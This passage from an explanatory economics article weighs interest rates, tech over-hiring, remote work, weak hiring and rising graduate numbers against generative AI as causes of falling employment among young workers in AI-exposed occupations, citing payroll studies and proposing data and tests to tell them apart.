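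Frank and colleagues got a different result using benefit claims. The apparent effect of ChatGPT's release on exposed workers was large and highly significant, but it vanished when they allowed the effect of interest rates to vary with an occupation's AI exposure. This is the strongest evidence that interest rates were the cause. However, rates were also near zero in 2020 and 2021, when office workers kept their jobs because they could work from home, so the adjustment may pick up some of the pandemic's effect.

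Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation. Rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell, but the payroll gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Lower rates can take a year or more to revive hiring, but it would be odd for the gap to keep widening so long after rates peaked.

### Over-hiring in technology

Technology companies hired heavily when the pandemic moved shopping, meetings and entertainment online. Job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell steeply. If those companies then stopped recruiting, entry-level workers would have had fewer jobs to apply for even where nobody used AI.

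A change in US tax law made developers more expensive at the same time. Until 2022 a company could deduct the whole cost of developing software at once. After that it had to spread the deduction over five years. Suppose a start-up earns $10 million and pays its developers $10 million. Under the old rule it owed no tax because it made no profit. Under the new rule it could deduct only $1 million in the first year, so it owed 21 percent of the other $9 million, or about $1.9 million. Frank and colleagues mention the change as a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs.

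Technology companies alone do not appear to explain the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, the estimate for young workers hardly changed, and leaving out technology firms made it only slightly smaller. The gap also kept widening after Congress restored the immediate tax deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

These tests don't cover over-hiring by banks, consultancies and other office employers, which also recruited heavily in 2021 and 2022. But correcting for over-hiring should return a company to its normal size, and young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen well below its pre-pandemic level relative to other jobs.

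### Remote work

Beginners learn by sitting near people who know the job. Working from home makes this harder and can make a beginner less worth hiring. Suppose a junior analyst earns $60,000 a year and does work worth $90,000. Supervision takes 10 percent of the time of a senior colleague whose time is worth $200,000 a year, so it costs $20,000. The analyst also has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming a senior worth an extra $150,000 to the firm, which adds $15,000. The firm gains $25,000 a year. If remote work raises supervision to 15 percent of the senior's time and cuts the chance of promotion to 8 percent, the gain falls to $12,000, which may no longer cover the cost of recruiting.

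Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, built a model on this idea and tested it with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations that suit remote work are mostly the ones exposed to AI. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Researchers who look only at AI can therefore mistake the effect of remote work for the effect of AI.

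The table shows how the share of new hires who were junior changed in 2023–25 compared with the years before. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed.

| | On its own | With both included |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Exposure to remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |

More than two-thirds of AI's apparent effect disappears, while most of the effect of remote work remains. Lambert and Schindler also found that, among employers with a similar mix of occupations, those that advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later shifted about a percentage point more of their hiring away from juniors. They don't claim to rule out large effects of AI, and their data stop in 2025.

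Lambert and Schindler measure remote work better than they measure AI, which may bias their results towards remote work. The remote-work measure comes from what employers offered in real advertisements, while the AI measure is a language model's judgement of what AI could do. When two causes overlap, the effect tends to be attributed to the one that is measured better. To test for this problem, Lambert and Schindler ran simulations that added random errors to the AI measure. Even with errors as large as the real variation, the effect was attributed to the wrong cause less than 5 percent of the time. But the simulations don't show what would happen if the scores were systematically wrong about which occupations use AI.

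When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure to the payroll data, the gap fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two teams probably disagree because they used different data. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and identified juniors by job titles and work histories, while the payroll records give workers' ages.

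The gap also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work can't be the direct cause there.

Remote work appears to explain more of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates than AI does. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) found that average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, while it fell slightly among older graduates. The increase was almost entirely in occupations that people can do from home, and it remained when the researchers compared jobs with similar AI exposure. They estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise, or about 0.4 percentage points.

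They also studied a large company that hired fewer inexperienced people when its offices closed and returned to hiring them when the offices reopened. But it kept choosing experienced people for teams spread across several places. This is good evidence that distance affects hiring, though it comes from software engineers at one company. Remote work is also a poor explanation for the gap's recent growth, since its share of US working days has stayed near a quarter.

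Deming thinks remote work and AI acted one after the other. When offices closed, companies moved their work into shared documents, customer service tickets and message threads, which AI can read. Research he cites found that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to invest in AI. If he is right, controlling for remote work could hide part of AI's effect, because remote work would have made some of that effect possible.

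### A market with little hiring

William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argue in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) that young people are suffering mainly from a low-hire, low-fire market. Higher Ed Dive reports that the employment rate of people aged 18 to 24 fell by more than 2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, with no comparable fall among those aged 25 to 64.

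Kassens and Rodgers (2026), in *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, tried to measure each cause's share by relating young people's employment in each state and month to the number of job openings and to employers' demand for AI work. Fewer openings accounted for most of the deterioration in employment, but demand for AI-related work also contributed, especially for recent graduates.

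A weak job market can also change whom employers choose. In a model by Forsythe (2022), a firm with few applicants per job hires whoever applies, but in a downturn it can wait for someone with experience. Employers would then hire fewer beginners even though the work hadn't changed.

This explanation treats job openings as a separate cause from AI, but an employer that gives junior work to AI advertises fewer junior posts. It may therefore attribute some of AI's effect to the business cycle. A general slowdown also doesn't explain why young people lost ground mainly in AI-exposed occupations, except to the extent that people enter those jobs later, after university.

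EIG's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* also favours the low-hire explanation over AI but acknowledges that "this is not a normal business cycle." The recent rise in job openings will help test the low-hire explanation. If a lack of openings was the main problem, the payroll gap should narrow once employers fill the 7.7 million jobs they had open in October 2026.

### Junior and senior advertisements

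If AI were replacing beginners, job ads for junior posts should have fallen more than those for senior posts. The New York Fed economists found that in occupations with high AI exposure, the two had moved broadly in parallel since 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet found the same with similar data. This weakens the case for AI as the cause, and also the case for remote work, which should hurt juniors more than seniors too.

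Lambert and Schindler used the same supplier's job advertisements and got a different answer. They counted those that asked for no more than three years' experience, and found that their share fell by about 3 percentage points more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with low exposure. The New York Fed economists relied on the supplier's "junior" and "senior" labels. Employers may have kept the junior job titles but started asking for more experience.

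Job advertisements are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI makes advertisements so easy to write that employers post jobs they have less intention of filling. A firm might therefore advertise as many junior jobs as before but hire fewer people.

### More graduates

The share of Americans in their late twenties with a bachelor's degree has risen from about a third in the early 2010s to about two-fifths. More graduates now compete for the same office jobs, so some will take longer to find one. This could help explain why graduates have lost their advantage in unemployment, a change that began before generative AI.

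A rise in the number of people seeking jobs exposed to AI can't easily explain the payroll gap, because it would usually let employers hire more people for less pay. The payroll records instead show fewer young people in those jobs, with little change in their base pay. That looks more like employers wanting fewer young workers.

Employers might want fewer graduates because new graduates are less well prepared. The pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who are now in their early twenties, and research by Bharat Chandar had already found that the average skill of American graduates was falling as more people went to university. A 23-year-old accountant would be a worse hire than 23-year-olds used to be, while 45-year-old accountants would be unaffected. This could produce the age pattern without AI, which is one reason to control for education.

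### Is education a rival cause or the way AI acts?

Education is the only control that substantially shrinks the gap on its own, from 17.9 to 9.1 points. Economists disagree about how to interpret this.

Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling or a general slump in office hiring, may have hurt educated young people after 2022. If so, education is a confounder, a separate cause that researchers could mistake for AI. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so they would do badly even if AI had no effect. In that case 9.1 points is the better estimate. Frank and colleagues take this view and think the market for new graduates has weakened in general.

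But controlling for education may remove part of the effect that economists want to measure. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, it should mainly hurt occupations with many graduates. Similarly, a doctor who compared smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs were equally damaged would conclude that smoking does little harm. On this view, 17.9 points is the better estimate.

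Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. The true effect could still be outside that range, because the lower estimate is uncertain and controls can't account for causes nobody has measured. The data also can't fully separate education from AI exposure, since graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

Looking at graduate and non-graduate occupations separately is more informative. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen overall, and only slightly more in the occupations most exposed to AI. That suggests a slump in graduate hiring that AI exposure explains poorly. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, young people's employment has grown in the least exposed occupations and fallen in the most exposed, which a slump in graduate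 hiring can't explain. The evidence that AI is reducing employment is therefore stronger for young customer service staff than for young financial analysts, although companies can also cut customer service jobs by moving the work abroad.

Frank and colleagues tested whether AI reduces the value of what universities teach. They used 3 million course syllabi to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework covered tasks that AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more such coursework found their first jobs slightly faster and earned slightly more. If AI had made their knowledge less valuable, they should have done worse. However, stronger students may choose those courses. The syllabi also end in 2017, so recent graduates' courses may have been different.

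However, the same data show that the pay premium for graduates whose first jobs were in exposed occupations, relative to comparable graduates, was about 70 percent smaller after ChatGPT than before. The starting pay figures are model estimates, so they are weaker evidence than the payroll figures, which show little change in base pay.

### Why an AI bust would make this harder

A bust would hit many of the same firms and workers that AI affects. Technology and finance companies, which employ many of the people in AI-exposed occupations, would lose revenue or investors. Young people's employment at these companies would fall even if AI never replaced anyone.

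A bust would also hurt the less exposed occupations, so they would no longer make a good comparison group. Electricians and builders would lose data-centre work, and waiters and hotel cleaners would lose customers whose shares had fallen. The table shows what the basic comparison would find in two busts, assuming AI alone would cut young people's employment in exposed jobs by 5 percent.

| | Loss from the bust, exposed jobs | Loss from the bust, other jobs | Gap economists would measure |
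|---|---|---|---|
| Bust hits offices harder | 15% | 10% | 10 points |
| Bust hits building and restaurants harder | 8% | 12% | 1 point |

In one case the method makes AI's effect look twice as large as it is, and in the other it almost hides the effect. Economists could not tell from the measured gap alone which had happened.

In an AI bust, comparing young workers with older ones wouldn't isolate AI's effect on jobs, because employers prefer experienced people in any downturn, when they have many applicants to choose from. Controls would help less than they do now, since an occupation's sensitivity to the bust would be hard to tell apart from its exposure to AI. Interest rates would probably fall at the same time, and struggling companies might adopt AI faster, so several causes would change within months of each other.

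Employers with little exposure to the AI boom would offer the best comparison. A hospital or a county government employs receptionists and accounts clerks, but its budget depends much less on technology shares than a software company's does. If such employers cut beginners' office jobs during a bust but kept their manual jobs, AI would be a more likely cause.

### Data that would help

Most of these disputes arise because researchers can see who has a job or which employers use AI, but rarely both. ADP removes firms' identities from its records, so the Stanford team can't check whether the employers that hire fewer young people are the ones that use AI. Frank and colleagues call for records that link workers to their employers' actual use of AI. Lambert and Schindler want such records for firms whose AI use doesn't simply follow their use of remote work.

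The United States already collects much of what economists need. The hiring records that Tucker used cover nearly all private employers but leave out workers' occupations. Adding job titles would show whether the ADP pattern holds nationwide, and whether young people whom large firms turn away find similar work elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of everyone's employment, age and occupation. Iscenko and Curto Millet would also track pay, job advertisements and the tasks that beginners do.

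Economists can test some of these explanations as new data arrive. The Fed is raising interest rates again, so if rates are the main cause, the gap should widen most in occupations that are sensitive to them. If remote work is to blame, companies that bring all their staff back to the office should hire more beginners. If AI is responsible, the gap should grow fastest where AI has recently learned to do whole tasks alone, regardless of interest rates and office rules.
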